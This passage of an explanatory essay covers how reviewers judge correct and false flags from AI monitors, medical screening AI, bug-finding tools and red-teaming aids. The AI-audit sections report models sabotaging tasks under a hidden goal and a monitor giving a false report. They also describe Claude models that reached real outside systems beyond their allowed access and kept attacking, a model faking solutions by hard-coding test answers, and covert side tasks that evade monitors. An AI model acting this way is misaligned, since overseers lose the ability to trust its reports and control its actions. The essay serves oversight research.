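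The benign models also aroused suspicion. One of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. A flag on that transcript would have correctly identified the misconduct, even though the model was not a saboteur. Bowman looked for further clear examples of sabotage by the benign models but could not substantiate any. He put the probability that they were saboteurs below 50%, compared with more than 97% for each real saboteur.

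The test is encouraging for human review of well-chosen transcripts, but it involved one expert and five models. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues think that models that conceal their aims or recognize an audit will be a harder test, which is still to come.

### What OpenAI's monitoring figures leave out

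OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The monitor reads what an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and the company sends the more serious cases to people. In March 2026 the trade publication IT Brief UK reported OpenAI's figures for the monitor's first five months, which covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level, meant for cases such as coherent scheming.

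These figures limit how often the monitor could have raised a false alert. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false, it wrongly raised a moderate alert in at most about 1 session in 20,000, assuming there were at least 20 million sessions. But the reported figures don't include how many alerts were correct, so the positive predictive value could be anything from 0% to 100%. Many of the alerts also came from sessions in which staff deliberately provoked the agents. Even when correct, those alerts may be weak evidence about ordinary use, where real problems are rarer. To judge the next alert from an ordinary session, a reviewer would need separate counts of correct and false alerts for provoked and ordinary sessions.

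Missed problems are even harder to count. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, as well as others they had not. That is a useful check, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison would leave out problems too subtle for them. The top level could be empty because no agent schemed or because the monitor doesn't detect scheming.

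According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and found no long-term deception. In separate tests, the same model was among the most capable Anthropic had examined at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the monitoring results less reassuring.

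### One transcript, two readings

Even a company that wanted to publish the share of correct flags would have trouble deciding whether some flags were correct. In one example OpenAI released, an agent received a long run of repetitive automated requests and began to respond to the sender in a strange and potentially harmful way. OpenAI judged that this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate anyone, but a commenter on a public forum thought the agent was deliberately trying to make the requests stop.

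The researcher who had presented the work replied that the agent's actions probably wouldn't have stopped the requests and looked more like a repetition of training material. Another reader then described circumstances in which the actions might have worked, and pointed out that the agent couldn't have known whether those circumstances applied. They all agreed about what the agent had written but disagreed about why it had written it, and the transcript doesn't settle the question.

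The flag was therefore right if it was only for dangerous text. If it was for deliberate manipulation, OpenAI's staff would count it as false and the commenter would count it as true, so the monitor's measured accuracy would depend on who scored it. Running the agent again under different conditions could make one reading more likely, for instance by showing whether the behaviour disappears when the agent can easily end the conversation.

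### How Anthropic revised its own first reading

In September 2026, Anthropic described experiments of this kind that it had run on more serious cases. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July, the company had called three of these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

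To check the first reading, staff restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible real harm more often but kept acting much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

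The same method weakened a reassuring result. One research model had stopped its attack as soon as it identified its surroundings as real, which looked like good judgment. But it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original transcript may have recorded a lucky outcome.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because statements in the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The same statements had at first misled Anthropic's staff, so the absence of a flag would not have been independent evidence for their interpretation in July.

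The incidents were hard to find. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out a group of transcripts that also had internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A coarse filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents, spanning seven runs, and no others as severe. Fewer than one in a million of the filter's flags led to an incident of this severity. Such a filter is useful only because a second tool, rather than a person, reviews what it flags, and the final count depends on how many real cases that tool dismisses.

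### Why claims about a model's internals are harder to check

The people who disagreed about OpenAI's transcript could read the same words, but a reviewer can't read a model's activations directly and depends on a tool to translate them. One such tool in *AuditBench* was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features with short labels. The researchers kept the 50 strongest features at each position in the text, then had a language model remove those that seemed merely grammatical and discard positions where the rest had no common theme. Another tool, the activation oracle, is a model that describes activations in plain language. The researchers asked it the same question five times at every position to get a range of descriptions. Without filtering, the output was too long and noisy for the agents to use. But a reviewer who sees the filtered output has no easy way to tell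 whether the filters removed something important or made noise look meaningful.

A label can also be accurate without revealing a fault. One target model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were relevant, but an honest model that was good at programming might well have them too. The agents went on to ask general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

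The best available way to check a claim about a model is usually to test what it implies about the model's behaviour. For a target with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent used the autoencoder to find features related to AI governance and criticism of government, then questioned the target about AI policy until the bias appeared. In one version of this target, the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and in 1 of 16 without it.

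This check fails when two different internal states would lead to the same behaviour. Mythos 5 could have done the same things whether it privately recognized that it was on the real internet or was unsure and didn't care. Anthropic's interpretability analyses suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, but the company calls this evidence weak. Planted faults don't solve this either, because researchers who train a behaviour into a model know what they taught it to do, but not what it represents internally at any given word.

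## When do reviewers dismiss flags that are right?

Researchers can count wrong dismissals only in cases where they eventually learn whether the flag was right. Breast screening provides such cases, because a biopsy or a later scan can show whether a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) was flagged correctly. Many reviewers in breast screening are also in the same position as an auditor who has read a transcript, found nothing wrong and then received a flag.

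### What German radiologists did with the alerts

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either found something suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her for further tests.

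The radiologists could choose, for each examination, whether to use software with AI support. If they used it, they could see whether the AI had labelled the examination normal before they judged the images themselves. An alert appeared only if they called the images normal and the AI rated them highly suspicious, so every alert contradicted a judgment the radiologist had just made. The alert marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

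| | Number | Share of alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 2,233 | 100% |
| Alerts the radiologist accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Recalls that followed | 541 | 24% |
| Cancers that doctors then diagnosed | 204 | 9% |

The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and 536 of the accepted ones led to no recall. In all, three-quarters of the alerts led to no further tests.

Doctors found cancer in 38% of recalls that followed an accepted alert, compared with 13% of all other recalls in the AI-supported group and 16% of recalls among women whose radiologists worked without AI. The radiologists and then the conference had probably picked out the most convincing alerts, and the ones they rejected may have been much weaker, so the 38% doesn't necessarily mean that the radiologists should have accepted more. The 9% in the last row is more useful, because it means that an alert had about a 1 in 11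 chance of being right even if every rejected alert was false. A second look was therefore worthwhile if missing a cancer was at least 11 times as bad as having to look again.

PRAIM doesn't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. The number would be zero if the radiologists sorted the alerts perfectly, and about 219 if they did no better than chance, because the rejected alerts would then contain cancer as often as the accepted ones. Eisemann and colleagues left this question to a follow-up after two to three years. The follow-up may not settle it, because a tumour found by then could have arisen after the scan. Some early cancers also never cause harm, and 61 of the 204 cancers found through accepted alerts were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive.

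Radiologists don't seem to have rejected the alerts by reflex. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on those it left unlabelled, though the 99-second figure covers both accepted and rejected alerts. They also saw alerts in fewer than 1% of AI-supported examinations, so the number of alerts probably doesn't explain the rejections.

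The acceptance rate of 48% may not hold elsewhere. Some radiologists used the AI software for examinations it had labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest, so they avoided many alerts. Vara, which makes the software, conducted PRAIM with the University of Lübeck, according to its *AI-Supported Mammography Revolutionizes Breast Cancer Detection* (2025). Vara's article on the results, *PRAIM*, identifies the study's second author, Stefan Bunk, as the company's chief technology officer. Vara's involvement matters more for the study's main claim, that AI support raised cancer detection by 17.6%, than for the count of rejected alerts, which is unfavorable to the product.

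### Do radiologists trust a colleague's flag more?

The PRAIM figures don't show whether the radiologists doubted the alerts because a machine had raised them. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a Swedish trial of 54,991 women that allow a comparison with human flags. Two radiologists and an AI each read the images, and every case that any of them flagged went to a consensus discussion.

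| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14%) | 9 | 3% |
| AI | 1,886 | 86 (5%) | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57%) | 9 | 3% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (39%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (83%) | 137 | 34% |

In the discussion, reviewers recalled women three times as often when the only flag came from a single radiologist as when it came from the AI. Yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. Reviewers were far more likely to recall a woman when two radiologists had flagged her, but if the AI had not flagged her too, very few of these cases led to a cancer diagnosis. The two radiologists may often have reacted to the same harmless feature. If so, the second opinion added little independent evidence.

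Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists relied less on the AI than on each other. But in remarks published in *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, they acknowledge that the AI may simply have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. In that case, the radiologists would have dismissed the same flags if a colleague had raised them.

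In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review marks that either an AI or another radiologist had made on the mammograms of 220 women, and hid the source for half of the cases. The radiologists dismissed 13 correct AI marks, seven when they knew the source and six when they didn't. The numbers are small, but distrust of machines can't explain those six. The 13 were the only correct findings overturned in any of the readings, so the radiologists apparently never dismissed a correct finding by a colleague. This fits the explanation that the AI's correct flags were harder to see than the radiologists'.

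These radiologists were also good at telling which flags to dismiss. They overturned 49% of the false alarms (193 of 394) but only 4% of the correct findings. Their sample was unusual, however, because more than a third of the women had cancer.

In a second German study, the radiologists' doubts about the AI look better founded. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added a different AI product to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women. By their counts, 861 cases reached the consensus conference only because the AI flagged them. The conference recalled 149 of these women, of whom 10 (7%) had cancer. When at least one radiologist had flagged the case, 15% of recalls found cancer. Grouped in the same way, the Swedish figures are 22% for the AI alone and 17% for the radiologists. The Swedish conference therefore seems to have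 been too sceptical of its AI, while the German one may have been about right. However, Lehnen and colleagues counted every dismissed case as cancer-free, so they couldn't detect a wrong dismissal.

An audit team can't conclude from these studies that its reviewers trust machines too little. But it can make the same comparison if it records who or what raised each flag and what a later investigation found.

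### What happened to women whose cases were dismissed

Norway's breast screening programme has follow-up data that the AI studies lack, though its flags came from people. Two radiologists score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and any score of 2 or more sends the case to a consensus discussion. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women, including 30,242 whose cases the discussion dismissed.

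Compared with women whom both radiologists had scored as normal, the dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer appearing before the next screening and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at the next screening. In total, 394 of the dismissed women (1.3%) were diagnosed with cancer within about two years. If their rate had matched that of women nobody had flagged, about 165 would have been diagnosed.

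The difference of about 230 is a rough estimate of how many dismissals were wrong, and it may be too high. Some women may have breast tissue that looks suspicious and is more likely to develop cancer. The later cancer may also have been unrelated to the flag. In an earlier Norwegian review of women doctors recalled and cleared, only 43% of the cancers that appeared between screenings matched the finding that had led to the recall.

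Even if all 230 dismissals were wrong, they make up less than 1% of the total. Accepting every flag would have avoided them, but the programme would have had to recall two and a half times as many women. Most dismissals were therefore right, but a dismissed flag was still a sign of higher risk. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest an extra screening after one year for women whose flags were dismissed. An audit team could similarly keep dismissed flags on record and retest those models sooner than models that were never flagged.

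Some correct flags come with almost no evidence that a reviewer can see. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, four Norwegian radiologists reviewed 120 cancers that had appeared between screenings although an AI gave the earlier images its highest score. In 27 cases, the AI had not marked the cancer's location. In only 25 cases, the AI had marked the right location and the radiologists saw a sign there that they considered significant, even though they now knew where the cancer was. In most of the other cases, a careful radiologist examining the mark at the time would have had little reason to accept it.

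In such cases, as with the support conversation in Anthropic's audit, finding nothing is weak evidence against the flag. The reviewer needs a different kind of test, such as giving a patient another type of scan or rerunning a model under changed conditions.

### Eight ways to respond to unwelcome evidence

A reviewer who logs a flag as a "false positive" may have set the evidence aside in any of several ways. In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) used examples from the history of science and from classrooms to sort people's responses to data that contradict their theory into seven types. A later test, *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), largely supported the list and added an eighth type, in which people say they aren't sure whether the data are valid.

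Suppose a reviewer believes that a customer-service model is honest, but an interpretability tool reports that the model represents its own answers about refunds as misleading. The reviewer could respond in several ways.

| Response | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Closes the flag without comment |
| Reject the data | Says the tool has made the description up |
| Express uncertainty about the data | Says there is no way to know whether the description is reliable |
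| Exclude the data from the theory | Says that honesty is about what the model tells customers, and leaves its internals to another team |
| Hold the data in abeyance | Accepts that the finding is odd and expects someone to explain it later |
| Reinterpret the data | Says the model is representing the customer's suspicion, not its own intent |
| Make a small change to the theory | Concludes that the model is honest except about refunds |
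| Change the theory | Concludes that the model isn't reliably honest and reopens earlier approvals |

Chinn and Brewer explain the differences by whether the person accepts the data as valid, can explain them, and changes their theory. Only the last response changes a core belief. The others aren't necessarily mistakes, since the model may really be representing the customer's suspicion, but they call for different follow-up. Rerunning the tool could answer a reviewer who rejects the description, while a reviewer who reinterprets it needs a test that separates the two meanings. If both dismissals are labeled only "false positive", nobody can tell from the label which test is missing.

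In some AI audits, reviewers' first explanation was plausible, but further work showed that it was wrong or too strong. For example, peralice at first rejected the cheating flags on Fable 5.2 as bugs in the grader. Anthropic reinterpreted its models' intrusions into real systems as something closer to operational failures, until experiments weakened that reading.

Chinn and Brewer were mainly interested in students who cling to mistaken ideas about physics, so most of their examples involve data that deserved acceptance. They also quote an opposing view from the physicist Richard Muller, that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time. This is a fair defence of a low starting estimate, but dismissing every claim has the same weakness as dismissing all 1,089 flags in the worked example, which would be right 92% of the time and miss every real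 problem.

The essay *I defy the data* proposes a way for scientists to doubt a result without hiding it. They should be able to say openly that they don't believe an experiment, and any experiment they want to discard should become a priority for replication. A reviewer could likewise record "I don't believe this flag" and request the test that would change their mind.

### Why a good flag can look like a bad one

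People find it easier to reject evidence when they have a ready-made objection. Chinn and Brewer describe an experiment in which students became less sure of their views on capital punishment after reading about a study that contradicted them. When the students then read criticisms of the study's methods, they became more convinced of their original views than at the start.

Anyone who reviews the output of a natural language autoencoder can object that such tools often produce false statements. This is accurate, but it applies equally to true and false flags. The tool's error rate already accounts for it, so it gives no further reason to doubt a particular description.

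Reviewers can use a known error rate as an excuse to dismiss flags that are right. In another experiment that Chinn and Brewer report, the psychologist Michael Gorman asked people to discover a rule and told them that a result contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. Although contradictory results were probably right, participants often rejected them, apparently because they assumed that each one belonged to the 20%.

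Some people dismiss correct results without a specific objection. Chinn and Brewer cite a study of undergraduates whose laboratory results were correct but contradicted their beliefs. Of these students, 45% said the results were wrong, and nearly half of those could give only a vague reason or none. An audit team could ask for a specific reason with every dismissal and treat a vague answer as a sign that the reviewer hasn't yet investigated.

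People also find it harder to believe that something happens when they can't explain how it could. Geologists already knew about the matching coastlines and fossils, but they resisted the idea that continents move until plate tectonics supplied a plausible mechanism. A reviewer who can't imagine how ordinary training would teach a model to mislead customers about refunds may dismiss good evidence that the model does this.

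### Bugs that programmers called false

Coverity sells a tool that finds bugs in source code without running it. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), Bessey, Block and colleagues at the company report from visits to customers that people who didn't understand an error labelled it false. When the tool reported that a program was using a piece of memory after releasing it, one programmer replied that this was fine because the program didn't request any new memory in between. Another insisted that the C language standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array, but the standard only allows a program to point there.

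Both programmers had a reason for dismissing the tool's flags, and their programs may well have worked when they tried them. But the programmers were wrong about the rules the tool was checking. Their knowledge of their own code, which is usually the best argument for letting a programmer overrule a tool, made them more confident in the mistake.

According to Bessey and colleagues, the problem gets worse as the tool becomes more sophisticated. To confirm a bug the tool found through a long chain of reasoning, programmers have to repeat that reasoning. If they give up and mark the report as false, they trust the tool less and are quicker to reject the next complicated report. Programmers can therefore be most likely to dismiss the most valuable findings.

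This account comes from the tool's makers, who had a commercial interest in the view that customers were wrong, and it describes memorable cases but doesn't measure how often correct reports were dismissed. But the mechanism probably applies more strongly to interpretability tools, because a reviewer can't trace an English description back through a model's activations the way a programmer can trace a bug report line by line through source code.

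### Radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight

People can also understand a prediction, take it seriously and still adjust their own judgment too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

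The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions didn't on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists working alone. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with what Bayes' rule would recommend and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

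Reviewers who give a flag some weight, but too little, can still end up dismissing it. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a disease at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds should rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If the radiologist moves only half as far on a logarithmic scale, they multiply the odds by 3 instead of 9 and get 25%. If they order further tests only above 30%, they will dismiss the prediction even though it raised their estimate.

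Treating overlapping evidence as independent can instead make people revise their judgments too much, so the two errors together don't necessarily make people too sceptical. Participants in Kovach and colleagues' face-judging experiment also revised too much when an AI contradicted a firm belief, but they were making snap judgments, while the radiologists were judging cases in their own profession. An auditor who has worked on a model for weeks seems more like the radiologists.

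Reviewers have good reason to dismiss a flag when they know a specific fact that the tool didn't have and that makes the flag less likely to be right. Clinical history can supply such a fact. A radiologist who knows that a patient has just had surgery may correctly explain a shadow that the AI flagged. Child-welfare workers have overridden risk scores that were wrong because of a software fault. In an AI audit, the reviewer may know that a suspicious file deletion was part of the test's instructions. A general sense of knowing the patient, the family or the model better isn't enough to justify a dismissal.

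### The 3CX attack

In March 2023, attackers spread malicious code through the desktop app of 3CX, a company that makes telephone software for businesses. They had broken into the company and added the code to official versions of the app, so customers received it as a normal update with 3CX's digital signature.

The security company SentinelOne reported that its software began detecting suspicious behaviour by 3CX's app on 22 March. Customers asked on 3CX's support forum whether the detections were false positives, and support staff referred them to SentinelOne. On 29 March, the security company CrowdStrike publicly warned of an attack, and the next day 3CX confirmed that its app contained malware.

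People had reason to doubt the alerts, because security software often flags harmless updates and this one came from a known supplier through the usual channel. The update was also digitally signed, but the signature was much weaker evidence than it seemed. A valid signature shows that a file came from 3CX's systems and hasn't been altered since. If attackers control those systems, their malicious version will have a valid signature too, so the signature helped to rule out a forged app but not a compromise of 3CX itself, which is what had happened.

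Reports from more customers didn't settle whether the alert was right either, because the same detector would raise the same false alarm on every copy of a harmless file. Someone had to take the app apart or watch what it connected to. The support staff instead sent customers back to SentinelOne, much like the reviewer who leaves a model's internals to another team. As a result, neither they nor anyone else at 3CX who could have checked the app had to decide whether the alert was right.

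People remember this case because the alert was right, and they don't write about the many signed updates that set off false alarms in the same month. The incident therefore can't show how often dismissing such alerts is a mistake. It does show that reassuring evidence may come from the system under suspicion, a danger peralice also met when reading Fable 5.2's explanations.

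## When do reviewers accept flags that are wrong?

A wrong acceptance is hard to detect later because the record shows that the reviewer agreed with the tool. The experiment closest to AI auditing lacked an independent check on which flags were false, so its results are weaker evidence of over-trust than they seem.

### Students who audited a shopping assistant

In February 2026, 71 students from one university course tested HAAC as auditors for Park and colleagues. Each worked for 12 minutes with HAAC's suggestions, detector and drafted reports and for 12 minutes without them, and about half started without them.

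The detector flagged 275 of the 310 probes (messages meant to bring out a failure) that students sent with AI help. The students' failure category matched the detector's on 264 of these, and their severity rating matched on 222. Students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without edits.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
| Attacks counted as successful | 11 (4%) | 51 (16%) |
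| Probes rated high or critical in severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

For the average student, the share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Park and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the student concluded that it had succeeded. They used a language model to extract that conclusion from the student's reflection and final report, and instructed it not to judge the conversation itself. The report was usually an unedited AI draft based partly on the detector's assessment, so some of the verdicts attributed to students may have come from the detector.

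The suggested probes may have worked better, but that would explain only part of the result, because students with AI help also did better with probes they wrote themselves. Of those probes, 12.9% succeeded, about three times the rate for students without help. Park and colleagues think students may have learned from the suggestions. The detector and the drafts could also have made students more inclined to call a reply a failure, as AI recommendations made Benk and Miller's participants more inclined to see a theme in a set of words. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

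### How many of the 275 flags were false?

If the students' verdicts were all correct, at most 51 of the flags marked a successful attack and at least 224 did not. In that case, the detector flagged at least 86% of the probes that exposed no failure. Even if it caught every real failure, its likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2, so a flag would have been very weak evidence of a failure. If the detector was always right, the students missed at least 224 failures. The success measure is consistent with both extremes and anything in between.

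The students' labels are also inconclusive, because a student could copy a detector's label without accepting its flag. At least 82 probes are rated high or critical in severity even though the attack counts as unsuccessful. Some students may have left the draft's labels in place without believing them, and others may have rated how bad it would have been if the assistant had done what they asked.

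The detector also looked for eight types of failure, including invented facts and unjustified certainty, while the students' verdicts recorded only whether the attack had worked. An assistant could refuse a dangerous request and still invent a product specification in the same reply. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a test of AI judges. The researchers tried to get a false claim into a set of answers and counted a flag as a false alarm if the answer had avoided that claim. When people re-examined 25 of these apparent false alarms, they found none that was clearly a false alarm. In 22 cases the answer contained a different factual error, in two the label was wrong, and one case was unclear.

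### Agreement is weak evidence of over-trust

The students could have agreed with the detector this often even if it didn't influence them, because they chose which types of failure to aim for before they started. A student who tries to provoke a safety failure by asking which supplements could replace a parent's medication will probably label the result "safety" whatever the detector reports. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which students had AI help. This would show how often the students were wrong and whether the help made them wrong more often.

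In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers inserted some wrong ratings into an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check them. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Counting an objection to a planted error as a hit, their sensitivity was about 1.1 and their criterion about +0.7. This means they could tell good ratings from bad ones to some extent but wanted strong evidence before calling the AI wrong. Some experts who didn't object may have been undecided.

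These figures also imply that an audit manager who saw only the agreement rate could hardly tell an AI that made no errors from one that got 5% of its ratings wrong. The experts would let 90% of the ratings stand in the first case and 88% in the second. In the second case, they would accept more than half of the wrong ratings.

The participants and test conditions also limit the HAAC results. Most of the students had never done red-teaming, they had 12 minutes and nothing at stake, and most of their attacks were a single message. A professional with two hours, like Bowman in Anthropic's blind test, can look for more evidence and drop a suspicion that doesn't hold up. The detector was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, so its flag rate is weak evidence about current tools. Some students still noticed the problem. One said that the detector "wanted to over report",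 while another credited it with catching safety failures they would have missed.

### Reviewers who edit an AI critic's list

False claims that get past a person are easier to count when that person can delete a tool's findings one by one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI with critics, models that list the problems in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the code, some from scratch and some starting from a critic's list. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. Those with a list often deleted comments and often kept them unchanged. Other contractors then rated the finished reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

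Contractors who started from an automated critic's list wrote much more complete reviews than those who worked alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's own lists, but more than the unaided reviews. The contractors therefore removed some of the critic's bad claims but let others through, and they would probably have made fewer such claims without the tool. The measure combines invented bugs with true but petty objections, so it is unclear how many of the surviving claims were false.

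McAleese and colleagues found that critic models that invented fewer bugs also tended to catch fewer real ones, and that longer lists of reported bugs contained more of both. They adjusted this balance by changing how strongly the system favoured long lists, but they didn't know which setting would serve reviewers best.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the criticism, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors checked "flawless" answers without a critic, they rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The researchers conclude that the critic had found errors people had missed. Such errors probably do explain much of the gap, especially as the 24% comes only from answers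 the critic had singled out. But a criticism was judged right because a person who had just read it agreed with it, so some of these contractors could have accepted criticisms that were wrong.

The critics in that study belonged to the GPT-4 family, and newer systems flag fewer nonexistent problems in some kinds of work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with no inserted errors, and a panel judged which of their flags were clearly false. The rate of false flags was below 9% for all but two systems in astrophysics and below 10% for six of nine in machine learning.

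Across the leading systems, the panel judged 30% of mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning to be false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. The benchmark didn't test how people respond to these flags, but a reviewer who has learned that a tool is right more than nine times in ten may extend that trust to its mathematical flags, which are often false and may take an hour to check. A team that audits AI models should therefore measure a tool's accuracy separately for each kind of flag.

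### A sound flag and a wrong story

A reviewer can also draw a false conclusion from an accurate flag by inventing a wrong explanation of what the flagged cases have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this happens with slice discovery algorithms, which search a model's results for groups of similar cases with many errors. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs, with an object detection model's errors marked, and described where they thought the model performed badly. Two algorithms, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, produced 40 of the groups, and another 20 groups contained randomly chosen errors for comparison. Three students saw each group.

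The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for DOMINO, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only DOMINO did significantly better than the random errors. Every marked error was real, so the false conclusions came from how the errors were explained.

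Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when they fit most of the photographs in a group. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses based on the two algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the algorithms look for errors, so they may select the failures from a set of similar photographs and leave out the successes.

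Suppose the model misses broccoli in 30% of all photographs that contain it, and also in 30% of those that show broccoli on pizza. If there are 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza, the model fails on 60, and an algorithm can put 20 of those failures in a group. A reviewer who sees the group concludes that pizza causes the failures. The 140 pizza photographs on which the model succeeded would refute this, but they aren't in the group. The reviewer has confused the share of these failures that involve pizza with the share of pizza photographs that are failures, which is another form of the base-rate fallacy.

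The three students also interpreted the same evidence differently. They all gave the same explanation for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and they gave three different explanations for 30%. Different explanations could all be correct, but a reviewer working alone would not learn that a colleague had seen another pattern.

The students had to write a hypothesis for every group, even groups that made no sense to them, and they couldn't test their hypotheses. Real reviewers can decline to explain a finding, so they may do better than 51%. The image model was also small and simple by today's standards. But newer AI agents still make this kind of mistake. In AuditBench, for example, agents misread a model's growing enthusiasm as sycophancy. Anthropic's review of model internals carries a related risk, because an AI model groups the flagged findings before people see them. If every flagged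 transcript in a group involves medical questions, reviewers can't tell whether medical questions cause the problem without also looking at the medical transcripts that weren't flagged.

### Explanations for a planted fault

The evidence in the slice-discovery study was incomplete, but in *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave people evidence that pointed to a fault, and many explained it away. The researchers watched 11 data scientists use one of two popular interpretability tools on a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They had tampered with the model's training data, for example by changing the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38. The model therefore learned that being 38 greatly increases the chance of a high income, and the tools correctly showed a spike at that age.

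Only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong with the ages. Kaur and colleagues planted or asked about six kinds of problem, and the average participant noticed about two and a half, even though any expression of confusion counted as noticing. One participant who saw the spike wasn't sure why it was there but decided it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the data, found the same pattern and concluded, "All's good!" The test couldn't have revealed the fault because it used the same altered ages as the model.

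Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning and showed about half of them false explanations, with the labels rearranged so that the least important factors appeared most important and vice versa. People who saw these versions were less confident in the model, so they did react to the content. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it as ready.

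The tools' charts showed scores for each factor. Depending on the type of chart, only 2% to 6% of participants could accurately say what the scores meant, and about half misunderstood them completely. Participants who had more experience with machine learning, or who read the charts more accurately, rated the model less ready. But experience alone wasn't enough, since one participant with four years of it looked at the false explanations and reported no red flags.

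Later research had similar results. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which both professionals and ordinary users misused interpretability tools, trusted them too much and misjudged models despite the extra information. All of this research concerns tools that explain predictions with charts and scores. A natural language autoencoder produces English sentences, so reviewers don't have to interpret a chart, but they may find it even easier to build a plausible story around a sentence. Auditors also usually start out looking for faults, while many of the survey's participants seemed to be looking for reasons to use the model. Auditors might therefore make the opposite mistake and combine harmless readings into a story about a dangerous model.

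### Michigan's fraud findings

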